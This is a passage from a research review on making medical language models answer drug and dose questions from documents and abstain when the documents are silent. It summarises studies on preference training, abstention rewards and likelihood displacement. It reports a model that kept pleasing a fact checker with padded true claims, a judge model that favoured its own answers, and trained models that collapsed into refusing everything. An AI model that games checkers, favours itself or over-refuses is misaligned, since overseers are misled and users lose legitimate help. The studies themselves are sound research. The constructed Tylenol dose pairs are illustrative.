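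In the experiment, the gain was small. Agarwal and colleagues measured how much each list overlapped with the drugs the patient actually received, dividing the number of drugs in both by the number in either. At the strictest of the three main limits, the overlap was 0.403 for the optimal method, 0.396 for the best repair method and 0.379 for the simplest one.

Even that limit allowed 8% of the pairs on a list to be flagged. The lists averaged about 27 drugs, or 351 pairs, so a typical patient could still have 28 flagged interactions. Setting $B$ to zero would exclude every flagged pair. That makes sense for combinations that doctors must never prescribe, such as the forbidden herb pairs in traditional Chinese medicine, but less so for a broad interaction database, because doctors sometimes prescribe interacting drugs deliberately and monitor the patient. With a looser limit of 13.6%, the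 optimal lists matched the real prescriptions slightly better, with an overlap of 0.421.

### Results from an online pharmacy

The best evidence from real use comes from Amazon Pharmacy, where a technician rewrites the doctor's directions in a standard form and a pharmacist checks them. An error at this stage, such as changing "once weekly" to "once daily" for methotrexate, can cause fatal poisoning. In *Large language models for preventing medication direction errors in online pharmacies*, Pais, Liu and colleagues (2024) describe MEDIC, a system they built to suggest the rewritten directions.

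MEDIC uses a small language model to extract details such as the dose, route and frequency. A program then assembles the directions using pharmacy rules and a drug catalogue. It stops without making a suggestion if, for example, the frequency is missing or a detail conflicts with the catalogue. The language model was fine-tuned on 1,000 directions labelled by experts and on artificial variations of them, but it needed no preference training.

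The team had people check for errors by MEDIC and two other models on 1,200 prescriptions. A model fine-tuned on 1.5 million examples made 1.5 times as many errors as MEDIC. An early version of Anthropic's Claude, given up to ten examples in its prompt, made 4.4 times as many, and in one case it added an extra bedtime dose of insulin. According to Stanford Graduate School of Business, standard language models also made more errors in early tests than the rule-based methods pharmacies normally use.

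MEDIC did better than the model trained on 1.5 million examples only because it made no suggestion in roughly 20% of cases, leaving those difficult prescriptions to the technicians. The other model wrote confident directions for them. In the remaining cases, the other model made about 40% fewer errors than MEDIC.

Amazon then used MEDIC in its live service. Near-misses, which are errors that a pharmacist catches before the medicine reaches the patient, fell by 33% for medication directions compared with the pharmacy's previous software. This was a before-and-after comparison, so other changes could have contributed. Near-misses would also have fallen if pharmacists had begun to trust the suggestions and check them less carefully, because they would have caught fewer errors. The paper doesn't report how many errors reached patients.

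People and software can catch different errors. *Locally Deployed Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Outpatient Prescription Review* cites a crossover study in which physicians working with a language model detected more medication errors than the physicians or the model did alone.

### Errors that pass every check

MEDIC compares directions with what the doctor wrote, so it would copy a dose that was wrong for the patient. The interaction limit in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment doesn't account for the severity of an interaction, the dose, the timing, or the patient's allergies and organ function. More detailed rules could cover some of these, but only if the record is complete. If a patient on warfarin buys ibuprofen at a supermarket and nobody records it, an interaction check will miss the interaction.

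A statement can also be consistent with every drug reference and still be a hallucination. For example, one of Hegselmann and colleagues' models hallucinated an increase in metformin to 1,000 mg twice a day. A dose-range rule would not flag this because it is an ordinary dose.

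## Can a model be trained to keep to the document and abstain when it is silent?

Training can make a model abstain more often, but in published experiments models have usually lost many correct answers too. In the most relevant medical test, a small model lost about one correct answer for every wrong answer it avoided. Preference training on supplied documents has improved citations more consistently than decisions about when to decline. None of the training experiments reported results for doses separately.

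### Three reasons to abstain

An answer can be missing for different reasons, and each calls for a different response.

| What is missing | Example | Right response |
|---|---|---|
| The fact is not in the label | The label gives an adult dose but none for patients on dialysis | Say that the label gives no such dose, and suggest another source or a pharmacist |
| The patient's details are missing | Someone asks whether to take more paracetamol but doesn't say when they took the last dose | Ask when they took it |
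| The model doesn't know | A closed-book question concerns the dose of an obscure drug | Look it up, or admit to not knowing |

A plain "I don't know" would be a poor response to the paracetamol question, because the person asking could easily supply the missing time. With the silent label, the model should say that the label lacks the information, because a reader may otherwise take the lack of a warning as a sign of safety. Bang and colleagues' system made that mistake when its search found nothing.

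### When does a guess pay?

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer loses $k$ points. If $p$ is the chance that an answer is correct, the expected score for answering is

$$p - k(1-p) = (1+k)p - k$$

This is above zero only when

$$p > \frac{k}{1+k}$$

If a correct answer earns 1 point and abstaining earns 0, a model should answer only when its confidence is above 50% with a penalty of 1 point for a wrong answer, 75% with a penalty of 3, and 95% with a penalty of 19. With a penalty of 19, a model that is 80% sure of a dose should abstain, because answering would lose 3 points on average.

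*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) starts from the bar instead. To make a model answer only when it is more than $t$ confident, a test should deduct $t/(1-t)$ points for each mistake and state the threshold in its instructions. (The paper gives a penalty of 2 for a threshold of 75%, but its formula gives 3.)

Ordinary accuracy scoring sets $k$ at zero, so the bar is also zero and even a wild guess has a better expected score than abstaining. The paper examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know", while the tenth gave partial credit at most. Developers who choose between models by these scores will tend to favour the ones that guess. Access to search doesn't remove the incentive to guess, since guessing still has a better expected score than abstaining when the search finds nothing useful.

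The right penalty depends on how much harm an error could cause. Abstaining can also do harm, so it may need a score of its own. If abstaining scores $a$ instead of zero, the bar becomes

$$p > \frac{k+a}{1+k}$$

With $k$ at 19 and $a$ at −1, for example, the bar falls from 95% to 90%.

A model can follow such a rule only if it can estimate its own chance of being right. In DoseBench, GPT-4o-mini was almost as confident in its wrong answers as in its right ones.

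Researchers also need to report more than accuracy. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban, 2026) uses two measures: coverage, the share of questions a system answers, and selective risk, the average penalty for errors among those answers. If all errors count equally, a model that answers 60 of 100 questions and gets six wrong has a coverage of 60% and a selective risk of 10%. Neither measure shows over-refusal, since some of the 40 unanswered questions may have had clear answers in the documents. In the paper's tests of six models on scientific claims and biomedical questions, withholding low-confidence answers reduced risk substantially at moderate coverage.

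### When the patient's details are missing

Models often answer even when a question lacks a fact that a doctor would need. In *Knowing When to Abstain*, Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026) studied this with about 2,000 multiple-choice questions from a US licensing exam collection and a clinical question bank. They used GPT-4.1-mini to delete the most important fact from each question, then tested models with and without an option to abstain.

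Adding the option raised the models' measured uncertainty far more than deleting the fact did. Part of that increase may simply reflect the extra option, because the researchers measured uncertainty by how many options remained plausible. Larger models, worked examples and step-by-step reasoning made little difference to abstention. Qwen models abstained slightly less often with their thinking mode on.

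Human annotators checked 49 of the altered questions given to Qwen models and judged that 38 warranted abstaining. The models abstained on only five of those 38 (13%) and on two of the other 11 (18%), so they were no more likely to abstain when they should have. The paper reports that 71% of the abstentions (five of seven) were appropriate, but abstaining at random would have been appropriate about 78% of the time, because 38 of the 49 questions warranted it. These numbers are very small, and the prompt encouraged guessing by telling models that one option was correct and asking for their best effort.

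Newer models do better in conversation, although how much better depends on the grader. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, Afrasyab (2026) deleted the second half of the user's final message in 50 HealthBench conversations. A good response would acknowledge the gap, express suitable uncertainty or ask a question. The table shows how often each model instead gave a confident, definitive answer.

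| Model | Graded by GPT-5.5 (%) | Graded by the three judges from other companies (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 6 | 8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 14 | 30 |
| Grok 4.3 | 16 | 21 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 28 | 33 |

GPT-5.5 fell from second place to third when it no longer graded itself. Favouritism explains only part of the drop, because GPT-5.5 was also the most lenient judge overall. After adjusting for that leniency, Afrasyab estimated that GPT-5.5 still favoured its own answers by about 10 percentage points, but there were so few conversations that this could be chance.

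Two independent clinicians were stricter than most of the four judge models. They reviewed 50 of the responses without knowing which model had written them. One clinician accepted 52% and the other 70%, while the judges accepted between 66% and 84%. The stricter clinician rejected about a quarter of the responses that all four judges had accepted.

The deletions were crude. Afrasyab, a physician, reviewed 33 of the shortened prompts and found that 14 were still answerable and seven were administrative or rewriting tasks. But restricting the comparison to clinical questions that lacked needed information widened the gap between judges and humans, so the faulty prompts don't explain the judges' leniency. The test also didn't measure over-refusal, so a model that asked for more information every time would have scored perfectly. These models probably don't do that, since all four scored at least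 91% on the complete conversations.

### When the document falls short

Abstaining is easier when the document contains nothing relevant to the question. Most models in FDARxBench recognised when a drug label had no answer, but this seems to be harder with long patient histories.

In *Can LLMs Reason Over Long Horizons?*, Akinrele, Amiri Golilarz and colleagues (2026) tested four open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters on 1,000 questions about artificial patient histories. In 286 of the questions, the history did not support the premise or the conclusion requested. Such a question might ask why doctors stopped a drug the patient had never taken. The researchers compared five ways of supplying the history, three of which are in the table.

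| What the model received | Answerable questions correct (%) | Unsupported questions handled correctly (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Whole history, as far as it fitted | 44.8 | 14.8 |
| Retrieved facts | 50.2 | 33.5 |
| Retrieved facts and excerpts | 63.1 | 30.9 |

Even the best method mishandled about two-thirds of the unsupported questions. The averages also overstate the benefit of retrieval, because Mistral-7B did unusually well on unsupported questions when given a shorter history. The other three models handled 14% of these questions correctly with the whole history and 24–25% with either kind of retrieval. The study doesn't separate over-refusals from other mistakes on the answerable questions. It also relied on judge models, and the two it compared agreed on only 79% of answers.

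A document that nearly answers the question can be more misleading than one that says nothing. In *CLADE*, Rayeed, Stewart and Ma (2026) tested what models do when a page about a drug names only the wider family of a disease. For example, the page might say that lovastatin treats hyperlipidemia when the question asks for a specific type. The models could choose one of five diseases or reply that there was not enough information. The table covers 481 questions in which all the wrong options were closely related diseases.

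| Model | Page names the disease: declined / wrong (%) | Page names only the family: declined / wrong (%) | Page names neither: declined / wrong (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24.5 / 3.8 | 55.3 / 18.1 | 83.8 / 2.5 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 7.5 / 15.1 | 18.1 / 44.7 | 45.0 / 24.4 |
| Granite 3.1 8B | 19.8 / 7.5 | 43.3 / 26.5 | 75.0 / 10.0 |

Of the answers the models gave, 84–95% were correct when the page named the disease and 45–59% were correct when it named only the family.

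The three columns cover different facts, so Rayeed and colleagues also compared each question with its closed-book version. A page that named neither the disease nor its family raised abstention by 28.5 points, but a page that named the family raised it by only 14.7. Just over half of the extra answers were wrong. The team also edited pages that originally named the disease. Abstention was 17.4 points lower when they replaced the disease with its family than when they deleted the sentence naming it, which is strong evidence that the family name itself encouraged the guessing.

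Simple remedies didn't work well. Qwen2.5-14B was no more accurate than the 7-billion-parameter version on pages that named only the family, and the models' confidence poorly predicted which answers were wrong. Prompting models to decline if the page named only a broad category raised abstention by 15.2 points on those pages. It also raised abstention by 9.1 points on pages that named the exact disease, which lowered correct answers by 6.3 points.

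The experiment didn't include doses, but drug labels could create the same problem. If a label advises a lower dose in kidney disease without giving a figure, a model may supply one.

### Rewarding "I don't know"

Developers can reward a model during training for saying it doesn't know when it lacks a fact and has no document to consult. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train two small models on medical exam questions from MedMCQA, with "I don't know" as a fifth option. A correct answer earned 1 point and a wrong one lost 1, and the team varied the reward for abstaining. The table's second column, calculated with the formula above, shows the chance of being right at which answering and abstaining score the same on average.

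| Reward for abstaining | Break-even chance (%) | Qwen-3-4B: correct / wrong / abstained (%) | Granite-3.3-2B: correct / wrong / abstained (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 65.4 / 27.3 / 7.3 | 44.8 / 48.6 / 6.6 |
| −0.5 | 25 | 60.6 / 39.3 / 0 | 49.1 / 50.8 / 0 |
| −0.25 | 37.5 | 60.0 / 33.3 / 6.5 | 46.4 / 46.4 / 7.0 |
| 0 | 50 | 55.7 / 27.0 / 16.0 | 15.0 / 6.0 / 78.0 |
| 0.3 | 65 | 48.0 / 10.3 / 41.0 | 0 / 0 / 100 |

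The models broadly followed the incentives. At a reward of −0.5, the break-even chance of being right is 25%, the same as for a blind guess among four answers, and neither model ever abstained.

Qwen's best result came with a reward of 0.3. Wrong and correct answers each fell by 17 points. Abstaining at random would have removed more than two correct answers for each wrong one, so the training taught the model something about which answers to withhold. Of the answers it still gave, 82% were correct, up from 71%.

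Whether that is an improvement depends on the penalty for wrong answers. If a wrong answer loses 1 point and abstaining loses none, Qwen scores almost the same before and after training. If a wrong answer loses 19 points, Qwen scores much higher after training, but it still averages about −1.5 points per question, which is worse than never answering. The test set had only about 100 questions, so the true rate of wrong answers after training could plausibly be between 6% and 18%.

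This kind of training can easily go too far, as it did with Granite. When abstaining earned no reward, Granite answered about a fifth of the questions and got most of those right, but when abstaining earned 0.3 points, it abstained on everything. The scoring did little to discourage this, because answering as selectively as before would have averaged about 0.32 points per question, compared with 0.30 for always abstaining.

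*To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) reports a similar collapse in models that search for information before answering. With a fixed reward of 0.05 for refusing, a model trained by reinforcement learning from scratch refused 99.9% of the time. Models that first went through SFT didn't collapse this way, but larger refusal rewards raised their precision while severely reducing their accuracy.

Jha and colleagues also tried teaching abstention through SFT before the reinforcement learning. In one version, they replaced a random 30% of the training answers with "I don't know". Qwen then abstained on 21% of the test questions, but its wrong answers didn't fall (27.3% before any training, 28% after) and its correct answers dropped from 65.4% to 51%. This fits Kang and colleagues' finding that randomly placed "I don't know" answers teach a model to abstain regardless of what it knows.

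Abstention is harder to teach when the model writes its own answer, as it would for a dose. Jha and colleagues tested this on maths problems, where Granite abstained only 0.03% of the time before training. GRPO compared eight answers to each problem, so at that rate only about one group in 400 would contain an abstention to reinforce. After training, Granite solved more problems but still never abstained. SFT on random abstentions did get it to abstain, but only 57% of the answers it then gave were correct, compared with 66% for the version that never abstained.

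Training a model to report its confidence may be more flexible than rewarding abstention directly. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) combined the usual reward for a correct answer with a Brier score, which penalises the squared gap between stated confidence and the outcome. A model that is 90% confident incurs a penalty of 0.81 if wrong and 0.01 if right. The method improved accuracy and the match between confidence and correctness. A hospital could then require 95% confidence for answers about doses and less for minor questions without retraining the model, if the confidence scores remained reliable on drug questions.

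### Preference pairs for answering from documents

Two studies from 2024 applied DPO to answering from supplied text. *Context-DPO* (2024) uses the standard DPO loss to make models more faithful to the supplied context. For medicines, a suitable preference pair might rank the dose in an updated label above an older dose that the model learned in training. That would help when the document conflicts with what the model learned, but it wouldn't train the model to handle questions that the document doesn't answer.

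*Measuring and Enhancing Trustworthiness of LLMs in RAG* (Song, Sim and colleagues, 2024) also covers cases where the documents are silent. Its method, Trust-Align, uses about 19,000 preference pairs. The chosen response answers with citations if the documents support an answer and refuses if they don't. When the chosen response is a refusal, the rejected one is an attempt to answer. The rejected responses came from a fine-tuned Llama 2 7B, so they contained a real model's mistakes, including unnecessary refusals.

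When the team left the unanswerable questions and their refusals out of training, the Llama models answered every question in the main test, whether or not the documents supported an answer. Llama-3-8B had the opposite problem when it was only prompted, not trained. It answered just 1.5% of the questions, although the documents supported an answer to 64% of them.

Across nine models and three test sets, DPO produced better citations than SFT in 25 of 27 comparisons, but better decisions about when to refuse in only 17. The table shows results for three of the models on ASQA, a set of general factual questions. The percentages are calculated from the paper's response rates and refusal scores.

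| Model | Answerable questions declined, SFT → DPO (%) | Unanswerable questions answered, SFT → DPO (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 21 → 11 | 49 → 58 |
| Llama-3-8B | 20 → 32 | 49 → 35 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24 → 29 | 47 → 38 |

DPO made the two larger models more cautious, so they gave fewer unsupported answers but refused more questions that they could have answered. It had the opposite effect on Llama-3.2-3B. Even the most cautious version answered more than a third of the questions for which its documents couldn't support an answer. Qwen2.5-7B had the best trade-off, as its rate of unsupported answers fell by nine points while over-refusal rose by about four. An automatic checker decided which questions were answerable, so some of these errors may be labelling mistakes.

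*MedTrust-RAG* (2025) applied a similar approach to biomedical questions and counted over-refusal as a type of error. According to an automatic checker, DPO reduced most types of error more than SFT did across three test sets, though the two were about equal on wrong citations in one set.

More recent work has moved towards reinforcement learning. *GRACE* (2026) trains models to answer from evidence and to abstain when the evidence is insufficient, and uses Trust-Align as a baseline. When it tests search systems, it counts a request for another search as abstaining. That makes sense for drug labels, where a model that can't find a dose should often search another section before declining to answer.

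*Abstain-R1* (2026) addresses missing details more directly by training a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, with SFT and then GRPO, to decline an unanswerable question and then either ask for clarification or name the missing information. Following that format, a model given the paracetamol question would say it can't tell whether another dose is safe, then ask when the person took the last one.

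## How should training pairs be built, and where does preference training fail?

A good preference pair for a drug fact has two answers that differ in little besides that fact, and the correct answer is the one that matches the drug label. A program can easily produce such pairs by altering doses. DPO can still fail on them, and one of its failures is more likely when the two answers are very similar.

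### A constructed dataset for one product

The pairs in the table are a constructed example, and nobody has trained a model on them. They are about Tylenol Extra Strength, which contains 500 mg of paracetamol per caplet. The directions on the Tylenol website allow anyone aged 12 or over to take two caplets (1,000 mg) every six hours, up to six caplets (3,000 mg) in 24 hours unless a doctor directs otherwise. Each prompt would contain the full label text followed by the question.

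| Purpose | Question | Chosen answer | Rejected answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct against altered dose | What is the most I can take in a day? | Take 2 caplets every 6 hours, and no more than 6 caplets (3,000 mg) in 24 hours. | Take 2 caplets every 6 hours, and no more than 8 caplets (4,000 mg) in 24 hours. |
| Correct against invented interaction | Which prescription drug should I ask about before using this? | Ask a doctor or pharmacist before use if you take warfarin, a blood thinner. | Ask a doctor or pharmacist before use if you take metformin, a diabetes drug. |
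| Abstention where the label is silent | How much can my 9-year-old take? | For children under 12, the label gives no dose, so you should ask a doctor. | For children under 12, the label gives a dose of 1 caplet every 6 hours. |
| Answer where the label is not silent | I'm a healthy adult on no other medicines. I took 2 caplets at 8 a.m., my first this week. Can I take 2 more at 3 p.m.? | Yes. Seven hours have passed, and you would have taken 4 of the 6 allowed. | I can't tell whether 2 more caplets would be safe, so please ask a pharmacist. |

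Eight caplets is a plausible mistake, because two caplets every six hours is eight a day. The label also includes the number 4,000 mg, in a warning that taking more in 24 hours may cause severe liver damage. A model could therefore copy a real number from the label and still give the wrong limit.

The chosen responses need to include similar numbers of abstentions and answers. If they were all abstentions, the model could do well in training by never answering. Song and colleagues found that leaving refusals out of the training data was just as harmful.

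A model might also learn to prefer "6" regardless of the label. To prevent this, the dataset could include the same question with the label for Regular Strength Tylenol, which has a limit of 10 tablets. With that label, "no more than 10" would be the chosen answer and "no more than 6" the rejected one, the reverse of the original pair. The model would then have to use the label to order both pairs correctly.

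Both answers in each pair have the same number of words, so the model can't learn to prefer shorter or longer ones. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) used a looser version of this rule in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*. They had a model write 10 answers to each question and paired a more accurate answer with a less accurate one only if their lengths differed by no more than 10%. Accurate answers tend to be shorter because they leave out false statements, so without the rule DPO would have taught the model to write less. Tone needs the same care, because if the chosen answers were always the cautious ones, the model could learn to sound cautious without getting more doses right.

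A real dataset would cover many medicines and keep some of them out of training. Developers should split the medicines by active ingredient, since the Tylenol range also includes 500 mg gels and 650 mg arthritis tablets, and a test on the gels would reveal little if the model had trained on the caplets. The range also has a new product that combines paracetamol with naproxen, so other naproxen medicines would have to go on the same side of the split.

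Testing a model on drugs left out of training can show whether it has learned to read labels and abstain, but not whether it has memorized more doses, because training on other drugs doesn't teach it the doses of the drugs being tested.

### When raters prefer the wrong answer

A human rater might choose the eight-caplet answer because its arithmetic looks right. *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* (January 2026) introduced F-DPO to address this problem. GPT-4o-mini first labels every answer as factual or hallucinated. If the chosen answer is hallucinated and the rejected one is factual, F-DPO swaps them, a step the researchers call label flipping.

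F-DPO also demands a wider gap between a factual answer and a hallucinated one:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{F-DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\Delta(y_w) - \Delta(y_l) - \lambda d]\big)\Big]$$

Here $d$ is 1 if the chosen answer is factual and the rejected one is hallucinated, and 0 otherwise. $\lambda$ sets the size of the extra gap, and the other symbols are the same as in the DPO loss. The researchers recommend a $\lambda$ of 100. With $\beta$ at 0.1, F-DPO would give a pair with $d = 1$ a weight of almost 1 at the start, compared with 0.5 in ordinary DPO. The weight would not fall to 0.5 until the gap in log-probability changes reached 100.

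The team trained seven open models on 45,000 general pairs, some of which included answers that a language model had deliberately corrupted. GPT-4o-mini then scored the trained models' answers for factuality from 0 to 10, and answers scoring below 5 counted as hallucinations.

| Model | Hallucination rate before training | After standard DPO | After F-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.424 | 0.302 | 0.084 |
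| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.072 | 0.080 | 0.008 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.182 | 0.238 | 0.082 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.258 | 0.290 | 0.154 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.432 | 0.400 | 0.300 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.072 | 0.092 | 0.068 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.098 | 0.142 | 0.116 |

Standard DPO made five of the seven models worse, which supports the concern about raters. F-DPO beat standard DPO on every model and improved on the original model in every case except Gemma-2-2B. The extra gap usually mattered more than label flipping. On Qwen3-8B, flipping alone lowered standard DPO's rate from 0.302 to 0.280, while the gap alone lowered it to 0.150.

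The size of the improvement is less certain. On AlpacaEval, a separate set of 805 prompts, F-DPO lowered the hallucination rate in four models and raised it in three, mostly by small amounts. The rate for Qwen3-8B, which had improved most on the main test, rose from 0.017 to 0.030. GPT-4o-mini also supplied both the training labels and the scores, so the models may have learned to produce answers that it rates highly. Its factuality scores sometimes reflected more than factual accuracy. In one published example, it gave an answer 1 out of 10 for factuality because the answer complied with a request for help breaking encryption.

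The drug label could replace GPT-4o-mini for pairs about doses. But F-DPO keeps the rater's choice when both answers are hallucinated, so it could still reward a limit of eight caplets over ten when both are overdoses. When the researchers removed pairs with two hallucinated answers, two of the five models improved and three got worse. Removing them still seems sensible for doses, because keeping them could encourage a model to recommend the less dangerous overdose.

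### Wrong answers that are too easy to reject

Exam questions are a convenient source of rejected answers because they come with wrong options. In *Ontology Concept Overlap as a Training Signal*, Tanna and Jindal (2026) used those options for DPO, training three small models on US licensing questions. The models wrote their own answers instead of picking a letter. Each rejected answer was one of the three wrong options, chosen at random.

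They compared DPO with SFT and with GRPO, for which they built a reward from three scores:

$$R = 0.6\,R_{\text{judge}} + 0.3\,R_{\text{concepts}} + 0.1\,R_{\text{consistency}}$$

- $R_{\text{judge}}$ comes from a language model that rates the answer for accuracy, terminology, evidence and safety.
- $R_{\text{concepts}}$ measures how many medical concepts the answer shares with the reference answer. It uses an ontology, a structured vocabulary that gives "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" the same code but heparin and warfarin different ones.
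- $R_{\text{consistency}}$ penalises padding and repetition.

The table gives each model's exact-match score on 500 test questions.

| Model | Before training (%) | SFT (%) | DPO (%) | GRPO (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini (3.8B) | 56.0 | 68.0 | 60.0 | 70.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 40.5 | 57.0 | 64.0 | 65.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 56.5 | 77.5 | 63.0 | collapsed |

DPO did much worse than SFT on the two models that started out stronger, but better than SFT on Llama-3.2-3B. Tanna and Jindal suggest that a random wrong option is too obviously wrong to teach much to a model that already knows some medicine. That is plausible, but they ran DPO only once per model. The training loss fell almost to zero by about step 400 and then rose again, so unstable training may also have contributed.

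GRPO's advantage over SFT on Phi-3-mini was only two points and could easily be chance ($p = 0.41$). On Qwen2.5-7B, GRPO collapsed between steps 250 and 500 at every setting tested. The paper attributes the collapse to the way its version of GRPO applied the penalty for drift. The two smaller models did not collapse under the same method, so this is probably not the whole explanation.

The paper's scoring also raises questions. It defines exact match as reproducing the reference answer word for word, yet Phi-3-mini's average word-overlap score after GRPO was only 0.20. If 70% of its answers had matched exactly, that average would have been at least 0.70. The exact-match score may instead count answers that contain the reference within a longer text. The printed formula for the judge's score is also flawed because it rewards the judge's certainty rather than a high rating, so an answer the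 judge was sure deserved zero would get full marks.

Even a sound version of this reward would be a poor check on doses. It compares medical concepts, so "6 caplets in 24 hours" and "8 caplets in 24 hours" would probably get the same concept score. The program that finds the concepts also missed about a third of them in a labelled clinical sample.

Poorly chosen pairs may also explain the mixed results of DPO on medical images. *Benchmarking Direct Preference Optimization for Medical Large Vision-Language Models*, from January 2026, tested nine variants on two models with about 7 billion parameters. In some variants, the rejected answer was either text that GPT-4o had filled with false details or text the model wrote after seeing a blurred image. Other variants contrasted a clear image with a damaged one. The table shows accuracy on questions about X-rays, scans and tissue samples.

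| Model | Original (%) | SFT (%) | Nine DPO variants (%) | Variants that beat SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Med | 38.7 | 41.0 | 39.0–42.0 | 3 |
| HuatuoGPT-Vision | 49.1 | 51.9 | 49.6–53.2 | 4 |

All nine variants improved on the original models, but they beat SFT in only seven of 18 comparisons. Results for written reports were even less consistent. Eight of the nine variants increased contradictions in LLaVA-Med's chest X-ray reports, often only slightly, while seven reduced them in HuatuoGPT-Vision's.

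Two experts also examined 40 of LLaVA-Med's image captions. After the model was trained on the answers that GPT-4o had corrupted, severe misreadings of the image fell from 82.5% of captions to 50%, but minor ones rose from 7.5% to 30%. This is an improvement, but four in five captions still contained some misreading.

The researchers then built pairs around mistakes that the models often made, such as confusing left and right. GPT-4o wrote each wrong answer by changing only the relevant word in the correct one, such as "right" to "left", so the two matched in length and tone. LLaVA-Med's accuracy rose to 45.5%, compared with 42.0% for the best of the nine variants. On questions about position or side, it rose from 26.6% to 35.9%. Some of the gain may have come from selecting training examples about these mistakes, since the SFT model trained on a more general sample. The result is still encouraging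 for dose pairs, which also change one detail.

*DCRM* (2025) turns this principle into a score for preference pairs. The score is high when one answer is much better than the other but the two are similar in wording and in the probability the model assigns them.

### When the right answer becomes less likely

The DPO loss can fall even as both answers become less likely. Suppose training changes the log-probability of the six-caplet answer by −10 and that of the eight-caplet answer by −40. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the loss is

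$$-\log \sigma\big(0.1 \times [-10 - (-40)]\big) = -\log \sigma(3) \approx 0.05$$

The correct answer is now about 22,000 times less likely than before training, even though the loss has fallen from 0.69 to what looks like an excellent result. The lost probability has to go to other answers. That does no harm if they give the same limit in different words, but if it goes to "no more than 10 caplets", training has created an error that neither answer in the pair contained.

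Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this effect likelihood displacement and show that it can happen in very simple settings. They trained OLMo-1B, a small open model, on a single prompt to prefer the answer "No" to "Never". The probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and "Yes" was among the words whose probability rose most. In a more realistic experiment, they used preference pairs to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, but its refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%.

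They traced the problem to pairs that look similar inside the model, and they measure this similarity with a score called CHES:

$$\text{CHES} = \langle H_w, H_l \rangle - \lVert H_w \rVert^2$$

As a model processes an answer, it represents the text so far as a list of numbers at each step. $H_w$ is the sum of these lists for the chosen answer, and $H_l$ is the sum for the rejected one. The score's first term grows as the two sums become more alike, and the second subtracts the chosen answer's similarity to itself. Two answers with identical sums score zero, and less similar answers of about the same length generally score below zero. Removing the highest-scoring pairs prevented the drop in refusals and worked better than adding an SFT term to the loss.

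The six-caplet and eight-caplet answers are nearly identical, so they would probably have a high score, but removing such pairs would discard the ones that best isolate the dose. Pairs with similar answers don't always cause trouble. The image pairs that swapped "right" for "left" improved accuracy, and Riyazat and colleagues' drug interaction pairs often shared an entire explanation. But doses may be at particular risk because few answers are right. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) notes that displacement can do harm when only a few responses are correct, and cites several studies in which DPO weakened mathematics and reasoning.

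Longer training can make displacement worse. In *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to summarise Reddit posts, making four passes through the data. Of the chosen answers that became less likely in the first pass, 99.63% became even less likely in every later pass. GPT-4 rated the trained model's summaries better than the original model's 51.8% of the time after one pass, but 34.7% after four.

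Part of the reason is that the DPO loss depends only on the answers in the training pairs. Pipano and colleagues show that the loss is also consistent with a version of the problem that penalizes drift from the original model only on those answers. Under mild assumptions, the best model for that version gives every answer in the pairs, chosen or rejected, at most 37% of its original probability.

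When training lowers the probability of both the chosen and rejected answers, that probability may move to outputs that were already likely. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) describes this in a small model. A model that already tended to give the general 4,000 mg limit could therefore end up giving it more often, worded differently from the rejected answer.

One proposed fix, Pipano and colleagues' SquaredPO, divides $\beta$ by the ratio of an answer's current probability to its original one. If the chosen answer becomes half as likely, its $\beta$ doubles, which strengthens the pull back towards the original model. Chosen answers still became less likely on average, but of those whose probability fell in the first pass, only 4.21% kept falling in every later pass. After four passes, GPT-4 preferred the model's summaries 51.0% of the time. After one pass, SquaredPO was no better than DPO, so its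 main benefit was protection against the effects of training for too long.

A simpler fix adds an SFT term that penalises any fall in the chosen answer's probability:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} - \alpha \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)$$

With $\alpha$ at 0.1, a fall of 10 in log-probability would add 1.0 to the loss, far more than the 0.05 from DPO. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) reports that a term of this kind largely suppressed the decline. It also cites a comparison in which none of 20 DPO variants beat the standard method after correction for multiple tests, so a new loss function is unlikely to make up for a weak dataset.

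The SFT term seems the best starting point for dose pairs because it lets developers keep the near-identical answers. Whatever method they use, they should track both the loss and the log-probability of the chosen answers on held-out drugs, since *DPO-Shift* (2025) found that this log-probability also fell on test data. A decline during training is not always serious. In *ACPO* (2026), which studied models that process images and text, DPO's reward for the chosen answers rose and then fell to about +2, which means that those answers were less likely than at the peak but still more likely than before training.

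### Pleasing the checker and saying less

A model trained against an automatic checker can score higher without becoming more useful. When Chen and colleagues asked one of their early models who Leon Wildes was, its answer identified him as an immigration attorney, included a caveat that it had few details, and then listed many correct facts about immigration law. A checker that counted true claims would have scored that answer highly.

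To study this, the team trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with several methods. Their checker, VeriScore, splits an answer into claims and searches the web for evidence. For GRPO, they used some or all of this reward:

$$R = \frac{F}{T+1} + \lambda \log(1+F) + \mu B$$

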